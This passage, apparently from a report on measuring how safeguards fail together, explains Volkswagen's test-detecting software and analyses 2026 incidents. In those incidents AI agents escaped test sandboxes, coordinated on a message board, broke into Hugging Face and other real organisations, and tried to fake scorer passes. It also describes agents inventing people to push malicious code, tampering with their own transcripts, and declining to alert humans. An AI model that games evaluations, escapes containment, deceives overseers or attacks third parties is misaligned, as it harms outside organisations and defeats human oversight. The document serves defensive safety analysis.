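### How Volkswagen's cars passed the emissions test

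In an official emissions test, a car follows a fixed schedule of speeds on rollers in a laboratory, so nobody needs to steer. Autocar's *VW emissions scandal* quotes the notice the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Volkswagen in September 2015. According to the notice, the car's software had a "switch" that detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that Volkswagen admitted to a second set of engine settings, intended to run only during certification tests.

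Software in some diesel cars ran full emission controls during the test and weaker ones in normal driving. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars had this software. Cars with the 2-litre engine emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), and those with the 3-litre engine up to nine times.

The evidence came from a small road study of three diesel cars, which the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned from engineers at West Virginia University. Slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) give the award as about $69,000, a little over a third of the budget they had proposed. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted each car with a portable measuring system and drove it on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. California's air regulator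 also tested two of the cars in its own laboratory. Their report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, identifies the cars only by letter, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that the two with the highest emissions were Volkswagens.

| Car | NOx in the laboratory, g/km | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the limit |
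|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | 0.022 | 15 to 35 |
| B (Volkswagen) | 0.016 | 5 to 20 |
| C | not tested | at or below the limit, but about 10 on the mountain road |

Both Volkswagens passed the laboratory test comfortably, emitting well below the limit of about 0.043 grams per kilometre. On the road, car A emitted about 30 to 70 times as much as in the laboratory, and car B about 13 to 54 times as much. Road emissions therefore exceeded the laboratory results by a larger factor than they exceeded the legal limit.

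### Why repeating the laboratory test would not have helped

The laboratory ran car A twice and measured an average of about 0.022 g/km, with a standard deviation of 0.006 g/km. A hundred runs with that spread would have reduced the standard error to 0.0006 g/km, but the average would still have been close to 0.022 because the software would have recognised every run as a test. A regulator who considered only random variation would have had good reason to trust the laboratory result, yet the same car emitted at least 0.6 g/km more on the road, about a hundred times the standard deviation between runs.

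Several checks also failed together. The cars had passed certification, the two sent to California's laboratory passed there too, and the researchers found no faults when they scanned the cars' computers before the road tests. It would have been a mistake to count these results as independent confirmations, because the software could recognise the conditions of both laboratory tests, and it was working as Volkswagen intended, so a scan for malfunctions would not reveal it. The cars also shared a cause of failure. Accidental faults in emission controls would have affected a few cars, but a single design caused excess emissions in hundreds of thousands.

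The road study succeeded because it measured the same gas under conditions that did not match the test. The portable equipment was probably less precise than the laboratory's, but even a 50% error would hardly have mattered when the difference was more than tenfold. A laboratory test could in principle have succeeded too if it had departed far enough from the standard schedule, for example by turning the steering wheel or running for longer. Driving on public roads changed many of the conditions the software relied on at once, so nobody had to guess which ones mattered.

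Emissions can also be higher on the road than in the test without any cheating. Hills and hard acceleration raise them, and car C exceeded the limit tenfold on the mountain road. Cold starts, which usually increase NOx emissions, don't explain the results, because Thompson and colleagues drove the cars with warm engines. Even a road test could have missed the problem if it covered only flat stretches of motorway, where car B met the limit with cruise control set to 120 km/h.

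The study showed a gap but did not establish its cause. Thompson and colleagues warned that their conclusions applied only to the three cars, and they suggested a technical explanation involving the soot filter for part of car A's emissions. ICCT (2014) soon combined their results with European data to cover 15 cars and 97 trips, which made it harder to dismiss the road figures as peculiar to a few vehicles. Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015, sixteen months after the university's report, under pressure from regulators who wanted an explanation. A week after its first notice, the EPA announced that it would add screening for such devices to its routine oversight.

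Developers of AI models that recognise tests have a harder task than the regulator did. The regulator knew which gas to measure, could borrow a car and drive it anywhere, and could compare the road figure with a legal limit. An AI developer often has to decide first what counts as misbehaviour, and ordinary use may offer few opportunities for serious misbehaviour. The car's software was also fixed, though Volkswagen could have rewritten it to look for signs of portable equipment if it had expected road tests. The researchers would then have had to change the conditions again.

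### Using these records to predict a new adversary

The two cases show that adaptation can be large enough to invalidate a frequency-based estimate. American hijackings after 1973 were between about 15% and 28% of the number expected without the new measures, depending on whether that number comes from Landes's highest forecast or the comparison with other countries. Estimates of displacement range from little or none among people who wanted transport to one for one among terrorists. Laboratory tests understated the Volkswagens' road emissions by a factor of 13 to 70.

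The speed of adaptation varied more. Dugan and colleagues describe a study by Holden of American hijackings from 1968 to 1972, which estimated how often and how quickly hijackers copied a success. Each successful hijacking for transport led to an estimated 0.75 further attempts, with a median delay of 60 days, and each successful hijacking for ransom led to an estimated two more, with a median delay of 44 days. Failed attempts had no such effect. Volkswagen didn't need to wait, because it knew the test procedure in advance and could install the software before the cars left the factory.

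Results from one group of attackers may not hold even for the same group later. Clauset (2010) used data on attacks, countermeasures and public opinion to study Palestinian militant groups, and found that their strategic calculations "cannot be treated as time invariant". Their behaviour depended partly on public support and competition between groups. Attackers can also respond differently to different countermeasures. START's *Modeling Risk of Future Terrorist Attacks* summarises a study of British measures against republican terrorism in Northern Ireland. Operation Motorman, a large military operation in 1972, reduced later attacks. A curfew, targeted killings and two criminal justice measures either made no difference or increased attacks.

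There is less independent evidence on displacement than one would expect from the number of publications. *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* (Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2019) concludes that many countermeasures have harmful side effects because they displace attacks or provoke a backlash, but Sandler also co-wrote both displacement studies of metal detectors described above. A systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada also found that metal detectors reduce hijackings and may shift attacks to other targets, but it found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures.

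Selection bias affects the Volkswagen case in particular, which is well known because someone measured the cars on the road and regulators pursued the result. If another manufacturer had used a device that nobody exposed, its laboratory figures would still look good. The case therefore gives no estimate of how many manufacturers cheat or how long a typical device goes undetected. Landes described a related difficulty with hijackings. The better deterrence works, the fewer attempts remain from which to measure it.

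Officials also have to decide what to record before they know what the next attacker will want. The FAA counted a hijacking as successful if the hijackers took control, reached their destination and avoided immediate arrest or death. This definition made sense for hijackers who wanted to reach Cuba or escape with a ransom. Dugan and colleagues point out that the four hijackings of 11 September 2001 were failures by the same definition.

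## Incidents involving AI agents in 2026

Investigators of AI agents also have to decide what to count. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each reported that agents had attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. These reports are probably the closest thing so far to a log of AI agents getting past safeguards outside a simulation. An analyst using them to estimate dependence between safeguards would find far fewer separate failures than the headline figures suggest, and would have to guess how many cases nobody has found.

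### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access or any intended contact with other agents. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. Agents could install software from a package server inside OpenAI's network, and they found ways to use that server to exchange messages and reach the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

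| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note for other agents on the package server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server, and around this time an OpenAI team notices the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator control of the server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to the run but advise that it need not stop |
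| 4–6 July | The agents' traffic brings the server down, and staff discover the takeover and rebuild it |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds working login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and run commands on 41 of its data-processing workers |
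| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |

The rebuilt server kept agents off the internet for less than two days. OpenAI had removed the agents' shared credential and blocked the paths they had used, but the agents found other paths. An estimate of how well the sandbox worked would have been out of date almost immediately.

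Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

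### Why 700 participants are not 700 failures

The agents did not decide independently to attack. About 20% of those on the board were taking part before one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation then rose to over 90% of the 533 agents active at the time. The agent that found this first way in had also found the credentials, and it shared both. Others built shared tools, and a few coordinators assigned tasks. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. About 95% of the agents were copies of one research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release.

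The formula that equated nine AI judges with about two independent ones also gives a rough estimate of how little evidence 700 such decisions provide. If the correlation between agents' decisions were 0.1, the 700 would be equivalent to 700/(1 + 699 × 0.1), or about ten, independent decisions. At 0.5, they would be equivalent to about two. Nobody has measured the correlation, but a jump from 20% to 90% after one discovery suggests that it was high.

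Suppose that another 60 agents had each escaped their sandboxes separately, for unrelated reasons. The shared message board and server would then account for 95% of failures counted by agent (1,200 of 1,260), but only 1.6% counted by event (1 of 61). The first figure measures how much of the damage came from a shared cause, and the second measures how often a failure event had one.

The first figure's 95% interval, about 94% to 96%, is misleadingly narrow for predicting the next attack because the shared cause arose only once. A single event in a given period is compatible with a true average of anywhere from 0.025 to 5.6 events per period. That range is more than two hundredfold, and it would be just as wide if 7,000 agents had taken part.

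### What the agents wanted

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked. Many had exercises with no valid solution. Within hours of starting the board, they worked out how to generate the secret strings without breaking into anything, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject strings obtained that way. They hoped records at Hugging Face would help them fake a legitimate pass. But OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, so they could have passed by submitting the strings.

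OpenAI interprets the attack as a search for solutions to copy. The two accounts overlap more than they conflict. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%, but the investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

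On either account, the exercises helped to cause the attack. Of the 898 exercises, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. A test set with only solvable exercises might have produced no message board, and OpenAI would then have had a much better record for the same sandbox and model.

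The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. Some wrote that it raised ethical problems, but the investigators found only one that refused to take part for that reason. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. Restraint failed in almost all of the hundreds of agents at once, partly because they treated the participation of others as a reason to continue. Their restraint therefore did not act as hundreds of separate safeguards, any one of which might have led an agent to report the others.

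### An attempt at a dependence estimate

OpenAI's dates can be used to build a rough log for two safeguards, the sandbox with its network restrictions and OpenAI's monitoring, including how staff responded to it. Agents got past the sandbox in four episodes: in late May, from 26 June to 5 July, from 8 to 13 July, and on 19 July, when they targeted OpenAI's own systems. In three of the four, a tool or a member of staff noticed something within about a day. The 19 July episode was the only one in which OpenAI also began to stop the run that quickly. It did so five and a half hours after the alert, and the agents gained much deeper access in that time.

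B's miss rate is therefore 25% if noticing counts as a catch, and 75% if only stopping the run counts. With four episodes, the 95% intervals are about 1% to 81% and 19% to 99%. Yang's results for AI judges also depended on whether a request for human review counted as a catch, but he had 560 cases.

An estimate of dependence needs cases in which A held as well as cases in which it failed. More episodes of the same kind would not be enough, because A failed in all of them. The agents also made unsuccessful attempts to get out, including three on 6 July that the rebuilt server rejected, but OpenAI does not report how many there were or how many its monitoring noticed, so the data needed for the comparison are missing.

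The four episodes also influenced one another. OpenAI trained the research model while agents were already using the package server to communicate, and it thinks this made the model more likely to come up with the idea of a message board in July. On 19 July, agents running a different model took control of the server again, using keys and code that earlier agents had left there.

After the attack, OpenAI tested some of the safeguards that had been missing. It ran its automatic reviewer, a model that checks risky actions before an agent carries them out, on a set of transcripts from the attack, and the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI also believes that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These results are encouraging, but they have the same limitation as Yang's fixed list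 of actions, because the agents had not adapted to either safeguard. The agents spent days preparing to deceive a transcript reader they had only imagined, and they would probably have studied a real one at least as closely.

### AISI's 122 runs

At the end of July, UK AISI found that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during one of its own hacking exercises. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had run the exercise 122 times with seven models, with open internet access and the developers' filters off. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to argue for its approval. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

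| Unit | With unsanctioned actions | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 2 | 7 | 29% |
| All runs | 10 | 122 | 8% |
| Runs of Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 21% |
| Runs of GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 35 | 3% |
| Runs of the other five models | 0 | 44 | 0% |

The table leaves out the 19 actions because nobody knows how many similar actions the agents considered or could have taken. The other units suit different questions. A developer deciding whether to use Mythos 5 for this kind of work needs the 21% figure, while the 8% figure depends on how many runs AISI happened to give each model.

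AISI writes that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents". Most came from one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, which left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. The nine runs could therefore reflect one unusual decision and its consequences, in which case the comparison between Mythos 5 and Sol is based on little more than one agent of each kind. Treating the runs as independent would ignore this possibility. It would give a 95% interval of about 4% to 15% for the overall share, and imply that a difference as large as the one between the models would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

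AISI had isolated the runs from its other systems, but the runs could still influence each other through the public internet. An analyst who saw only the list of runs would have had no reason to doubt that they were independent.

The attempt to add malicious code was a near-miss because a volunteer who maintained the project rejected the code. To decide how much weight to give the near-miss, an analyst would need to know the probability that such a volunteer would be fooled. One rejection in one attempt is compatible with a probability as high as 97.5%.

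### A shared mistake at Anthropic

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Four of the six hit the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents, which involved three different models. One incident also affected bystanders, when malicious software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.

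All six runs shared a cause, a misunderstanding about internet access between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Claude's instructions said it had no access, but the connection was open. Anthropic lists several precautions that could have prevented the break-ins or made them less likely, such as checking every network path beforehand and watching the logs during the tests. These safeguards are nominally separate, but people who think an environment is cut off from the internet have little reason to watch for traffic from it.

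The mistake also weakened Claude's own judgement as a safeguard, because that judgement relied on the same false statement. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. The third model, an internal research version, stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign that newer models behave better, but adds that three cases under different conditions are not a controlled comparison.

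Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while AISI's ten in 122 is about one in 12, nearly 2,000 times as high. Differences between models can't account for much of this gap, since Mythos 5 appears in both records. The likelier reason is that every agent in AISI's exercise had open internet access, whereas most of the runs Anthropic reviewed probably offered no easy way out. Applying either rate to another setting would require knowing how often agents there would have a way out.

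### How long discovery took

The delay between an event and its discovery gives some idea of how many near-misses a record might be missing at any given time.

| Case | Began | Who noticed, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes between OpenAI's agents | 12 May | An OpenAI team, around 26 May | About 2 weeks |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | 2 days; 9 days |
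| AISI's exercise | 25 July | AISI's general security monitoring, 28 July | 3 days |
| Anthropic's earliest incident | April | Anthropic's review, 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks |

These delays are not long by the standards of computer security, but they are long compared with how fast the agents worked. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrative access across several parts in less than 13 hours.

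Delays make recent months look safer than they were. Suppose incidents happen at a steady rate and take m months on average to come to light, with delays that follow an exponential distribution. The share of incidents from the last T months that an analyst already knows about is

share known = 1 − (m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m))

With an average delay of three months, the analyst would know about 57% of the incidents from the past six months but only 15% of those from the past month. Incidents would seem to be falling even if their rate had not changed. Insurers have the same problem with claims that customers have not yet filed, and correct for it by dividing each month's count by the share of claims they expect to have received so far.

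That correction assumes that delays follow a stable pattern and that every incident eventually comes to light. The 2026 discoveries don't fit the first assumption well, because one led to another. Hugging Face's records helped OpenAI identify its own agents, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look. Anthropic might otherwise not have discovered any of its three incidents, since neither of the two affected organisations it had reached had noticed anything. The cluster of reports in late July therefore partly reflects when people searched.

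The second assumption can't be checked from the reports. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. A longer list helps show what kinds of failure occur, but nobody can calculate a rate from it without knowing how many runs were examined and how many weren't.

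### Whether the incidents count as warnings

These agents acted openly. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages where OpenAI's staff could read them, brought down a server and wrote out their plans in their reasoning. So many warnings count against the claim that misbehaving AI systems will give none before they do serious harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June the company had a near-miss on record, and staff knew which test had caused it, but they judged it too minor to stop the run. Counting near-misses more accurately would not have helped if staff had then given this one almost no weight.

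Other agents might be quieter than the ones in this attack, which were trying to deceive an automated scorer. The investigators found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. Many of the agents also had little to lose, since each agent's run ended when it had used up its computing budget. Coordinators looked for agents with little budget left to carry out experiments that might ruin the agents' own results, and one agent with a very large budget hesitated at length before it agreed. This roughly fits the patience rule, and a system that expected to stay in service for months would have had more reason to hold back.

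One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and suggested that it might be the last. The incident doesn't establish that later systems will hide better, but at least 20% of the agents whose transcripts the investigators studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records. About 7% succeeded in places, making a transcript show a different command or result from the real one. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of such tampering but could not rule out subtler cases.

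Wijk and colleagues read the transcripts mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They had six days to get through roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had little choice. They acknowledge that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and that they might not have noticed if it had lied. Most of the transcripts came from a search for agents that used the main message board, so they would probably not include an agent that misbehaved alone without visiting the board.

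## What can still be estimated, and how

The incident reports of 2026 can't be used to calculate a joint failure rate, because nobody knows how many other agents had an opportunity to misbehave, or how many misbehaved unnoticed. Developers can still estimate more modest quantities, such as the highest joint failure rate that known types of attack could produce, or the effort a skilled team needs to get past every safeguard. None of these estimates requires a stable mix of attacks. They all make other assumptions, though upper limits on the joint failure rate need the fewest.

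### Limits that hold for any mix of known attacks

However dependent two safeguards are, their joint failure rate can't exceed the smaller of their miss rates, because every joint failure is also a miss by the better safeguard. If safeguard A misses 5% of harmful attempts and safeguard B misses 1%, at most 1% get past both, as long as those miss rates stay fixed.

Littlewood and Strigini apply the rule to each type of attack and then average over the types:

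joint failure rate ≤ Σ (share of type i) × (smaller miss rate for type i)

In the example with three types of attack on a chatbot, this gives 0.49 × 2% + 0.49 × 2% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 3%. That is much closer to the true rate of 1.1% than the 16.7% limit from the overall miss rates, but it still depends on the old attack mix. A developer can avoid that dependence by using the limit for the worst type, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. That limit is 50%, or 25% if the safeguards fail independently within each type, and it holds however attackers divide their attempts among the three types.

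An attacker can still break both limits by finding one message that always gets past both safeguards and repeating it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that misses are independent within a type if at least one safeguard is about equally likely to miss every attack of that type. This condition is enough for both limits to hold when attackers don't know which messages work. When they do know, the 50% limit requires one safeguard to have the same chance of missing every attack of a type, and the 25% limit requires this of both.

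Dividing the types more finely brings the safeguards closer to this condition, but each new type needs its own tests. The old log had only 20 attempts of type three. If a safeguard missed ten of them, the 95% interval for its miss rate is 27% to 73%. A developer who writes 1,000 test messages of that type can narrow this to about 47% to 53% if the safeguard again misses half, without waiting for attackers. With 50 types, the developer has 50 chances to set a limit too low, and needs 99.9% confidence in each limit to be 95% confident in all of them together. For a safeguard that never fails a test, this takes about 2.3 times as many tests per type.

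A limit of 25% is a poor forecast of everyday failures, but it can help a developer decide what to fix. Suppose the developer can reduce A's miss rate either from 30% to 10% on type two or from 50% to 30% on type three. Under the old mix, either improvement would lower the joint failure rate from 1.09% to 0.89%. If safeguards fail independently within each type, the worst-type rate stays at 25% after the first improvement and falls to 15% after the second. The developer should therefore work on type three unless there is a good reason to expect the old mix to last.

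The calculation doesn't cover types of attack that nobody has thought of, and the only safe upper limit for them is 100%. Statisticians can estimate how often new types will appear from the number that have appeared only once. If five of 1,000 attempts were each the only one of their type, there is about a 0.5% chance that the next attempt will be of a new type. But this assumes that the next attempt comes from the same population as the last thousand, which isn't true if the attacker is deliberately searching for a new type.

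### The floor under extra safeguards

Adding safeguards reduces joint failure only until a shared cause dominates. *SAGE* gives a formula for this. Let γ be the probability of a shared cause that may defeat every safeguard, and suppose that without it the safeguards fail independently with miss rates of at most ε₁, ε₂ and so on. Then

joint failure rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × (ε₁ × ε₂ × …)

The next table uses an invented γ of 0.1% and safeguards that each miss 5%.

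| Number of safeguards | Limit on joint failure | Limit without the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 0.112% | 0.0125% |
| 4 | 0.1006% | 0.0006% |
| 10 | 0.1000% | about 1 in 10 trillion |

The third safeguard is worth having, but the fourth adds very little. A developer who wants to prove that joint failures happen less than once in 10,000 attempts can't do so by adding or improving safeguards while γ is one in 1,000. The developer has to make the shared cause rarer, for example by using safeguards with different suppliers, training data and kinds of input.

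If the cause always defeats every safeguard, γ is also a lower bound on the actual joint failure rate. If it sometimes leaves one safeguard working, the actual rate may be below γ, but the developer can't prove that from γ and the miss rates alone.

*SAGE* treats γ as something to measure through red-teaming and similar exercises. For accidents, γ is how often the cause arises. For an attacker, γ is the chance that this attacker has found the shared weakness and can use it, so it is 100% for an attacker who already can. Tests that never include the cause can't measure γ, as with the dormant trigger. Listing a known shared weakness as a separate attack type with a miss rate of 100% is therefore safer. The worst-type limit then stays at 100% until someone fixes the weakness.

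### Choosing a defence for several possible attackers

Planning for the worst type of attack can be wasteful if few attackers could use it. A model of the adversary may narrow the possibilities. Brown and Cox show what such a model can add with their example of two ports. An attack has a 30% chance of success at the northern port and a 60% chance at the southern one, and a successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The defender can concentrate on one port, which reduces the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or split the budget, which reduces them to 200,000 at either port.

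Under a conventional analysis, the attacker is expected to strike the southern port, so the defender should guard it. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether the southern attack would work, and turns north if it wouldn't. Guarding the southern port then saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000). Splitting the defence saves an expected 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 in the south plus 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 in the north).

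The better choice therefore depends on what the attacker can find out. The table gives expected deaths for three possible attackers.

| What the attacker can investigate | Guard the southern port | Split the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither port | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| The southern port | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both, preferring the north if both attacks would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox use the term "uncertainty set" for the set of attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows. They recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence whose worst result across the set is least bad. Here that means splitting the defence, which limits expected deaths to 144,000 instead of 342,000. But if the attacker can't investigate either port, splitting the defence leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than guarding the southern one. If a defender thought only the first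 two attackers were possible and could put a probability on each, they should split the defence if the second had more than a 62.5% chance.

The defender only needs to know about research findings that could change the attacker's choice. In another version of the example, research changes the southern attack's estimated chance of success to 40% or 80% and the northern one's to 25% or 35%. The attacker still chooses the southern port every time, so the defender is right to guard it.

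The best defence also depends on the attacker's goal. Brown and Cox assume that the attacker only wants an attack to succeed, however many people it kills. Suppose the attacker instead wants to kill as many people as possible, can see the defences and can't investigate either port. If the defender guards the southern port, the attacker attacks the northern one and kills an expected 300,000 people. If the defender splits the budget, the attacker attacks the southern port and kills an expected 120,000. Splitting is now better even though the attacker does no research.

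*Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments* (Brown, Carlyle and Wood, 2008) applies the same principle to a limited budget for defences against bioterrorism. Its model looks for the combination of defences that minimises the greatest risk an intelligent attacker could create. The model needs a list of the attacks and the harm each would do, but not the probability of each attack.

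*SAGE* has a formula for moving gradually from the recorded frequencies to the worst case. It was designed for judging individual requests, but it applies equally well to attack mixes. The developer chooses a tolerance, e, for the share of future attacks that may not follow the old mix, and calculates

highest joint failure rate = (1 − e) × (rate in the old mix) + e × (rate for the worst type)

| Share that may depart from the old mix | Worst type is type three (25%) | Worst type is unknown (100%) |
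|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 11% |
| 50% | 13% | 51% |
| 100% | 25% | 100% |

A developer who can tolerate a joint failure rate of 3.5% can therefore accept a departure of up to 10% from the old mix, provided the new attacks belong to known types. Past data can't be used to estimate e, but to use the formula the developer has to state how much of the old record they assume still applies, and others can challenge that figure.

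### Simulating the attacker's decision

Some methods go further and put probabilities on the attacker's choice. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) models bioterrorism in three stages. The defender invests in protection, the attacker chooses an attack, and the defender responds. An analyst can solve such a model backwards by finding the best response to each attack, then the attacker's best choice given those responses, and finally the best initial investment. Unlike miss rates, this approach accounts for how a fast response can make an attack less attractive without stopping any more attempts. The paper demonstrates the model only on notional data.

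Game theorists usually assume common knowledge, meaning that both sides know each other's goals and beliefs, or at least share the same probabilities for them. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, consider this unrealistic when opponents are trying to hide what they know. In their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, the analyst advises only the defender. The defender describes a range of possible attackers, each with goals and beliefs about what will work. The analyst draws thousands of them at random, calculates the best attack for each, and uses the share who choose a given attack as the probability of that attack.

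Suppose every attacker of the chatbot knows the joint failure rates for the three types, and only type three takes any effort. If an attacker values success at 1, type three is worthwhile when the effort, on the same scale, is less than the extra chance of success, which is 25% − 0.6% = 24.4%. If the developer thinks the effort is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, about 24% of simulated attackers choose type three, and the joint failure rate is 6.6%. If the range is 0 to 10, only 2.4% choose it and the rate is 1.2%. The second rate is close to the historical rate, but that doesn't confirm the model, because past attackers may have avoided type three for a different reason, such as not knowing about it.

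An attacker's beliefs about the defender can matter too. In one of Rios and Rios Insua's examples, the government decides whether to put undercover marshals on aircraft, and a potential hijacker's choice depends partly on whether he expects them. To predict his choice, the government has to consider what he thinks it will do, which depends on what he thinks it expects of him, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua stop at the point where the government has no more useful information, assign a deliberately vague probability there, and check whether changing that probability alters the recommendation.

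In another of their examples, a defender has split resources equally between two sites. The attacker can see any resources move but doesn't know the original split. An attack on a site fails with a probability equal to that site's share of the resources. The defender believes the attacker overestimates site 1's original share. The analysis recommends moving 15% of the resources from site 1 to site 2, because the attacker will probably still consider site 2 the weaker target. In the simulation, the attacker has a 94% chance of striking site 2, so the overall chance that the attack fails is about 63%.

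Dividing the resources evenly would guarantee the defender a 50% chance of stopping any attacker. Following the recommendation raises that chance by 13 percentage points if the simulation is right, but lowers it to 35% if the attacker strikes site 1 instead. The recommendation could be worth following if intelligence officers know what the attacker believes. Otherwise, the even split is probably the better choice.

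Analysts can also use a range of prior expectations instead of simulating decisions. Troffaes and colleagues do this for the system with four redundant components and 36 recorded failures, none of which involved all four. The prior's influence depends on s, which they interpret as the number of single-component failures needed to halve the highest probability the analyst allows for a multiple failure. With s between 1 and 10 and a prior expectation of 0.005, the estimated share of failures involving all four components is between 0.00014 and 0.0011.

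Ten failures of single pumps are some evidence of how often pumps fail together, but ten clumsy attempts that beat one filter are much weaker evidence of what a careful attacker could do. An analyst who considers such attempts nearly irrelevant could set s at 1,000, and the upper estimate after 36 failures would then be 0.0048, almost the same as before any data. The calculation is still simple, but the answer comes almost entirely from the analyst. The model also assumes that failures arrive at random, which is reasonable for pumps.

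All these methods need assumptions about what the adversary wants and knows. Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, compared several approaches to screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They concluded that an attacker's likely decisions are hard to judge, especially when the attacker adapts to the defences, and that modelling the attacker's decision helps by breaking the task into smaller judgements. Some of those judgements are harder to make about a scheming AI system than about a terrorist group. Intelligence agencies can study a group's statements, members and past attacks, but developers have little comparable evidence about what a scheming system would want. Rios and Rios Insua also assume that attackers choose whatever best serves their goals given their beliefs, but the overconfident models in the earlier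 experiments would often have misjudged which choice that was.

### Random inspection

Reviewers can avoid having to predict the adversary's choices by selecting some of what they examine at random. Suppose they examine a random 10% of an AI agent's actions and recognise 90% of the harmful acts in that sample. Each harmful act then has a 9% chance of detection, and the chance of detecting at least one of h harmful acts is 1 − 0.91^h.

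| Harmful acts | Chance of detecting at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 25 | 91% |
| 50 | 99% |

The 10% chance of selection comes from the developer's random number generator, so the agent can't lower it by waiting for a good moment. Each selection is independent even if the acts aren't, so it doesn't matter whether the agent spreads its harmful acts over a year or commits them all in an hour. This is an advantage over incident counts, in which 700 agents following one another may amount to only a few independent events.

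Auditors use the same reasoning when they check a sample of invoices for fraud. If reviewers find nothing, the developer can rule out 32 or more harmful acts with 95% confidence, because 0.91³² is just below 5%. If they find three, the estimated total is 3/0.09, or about 33, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 97. The interval is wide, but the estimate includes acts that nobody noticed at the time.

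Random inspection is especially useful for measuring dependence because it can find joint failures that left no alert. Reviewers have to examine the selected actions whether or not a monitor flagged them. The developer should also run every safeguard on these actions, including those that normally wouldn't run after an earlier safeguard had blocked the action. The results then fill all four cells of a table like the one for the invented log of 1,000 attempts, with a tenth of the work of reviewing everything.

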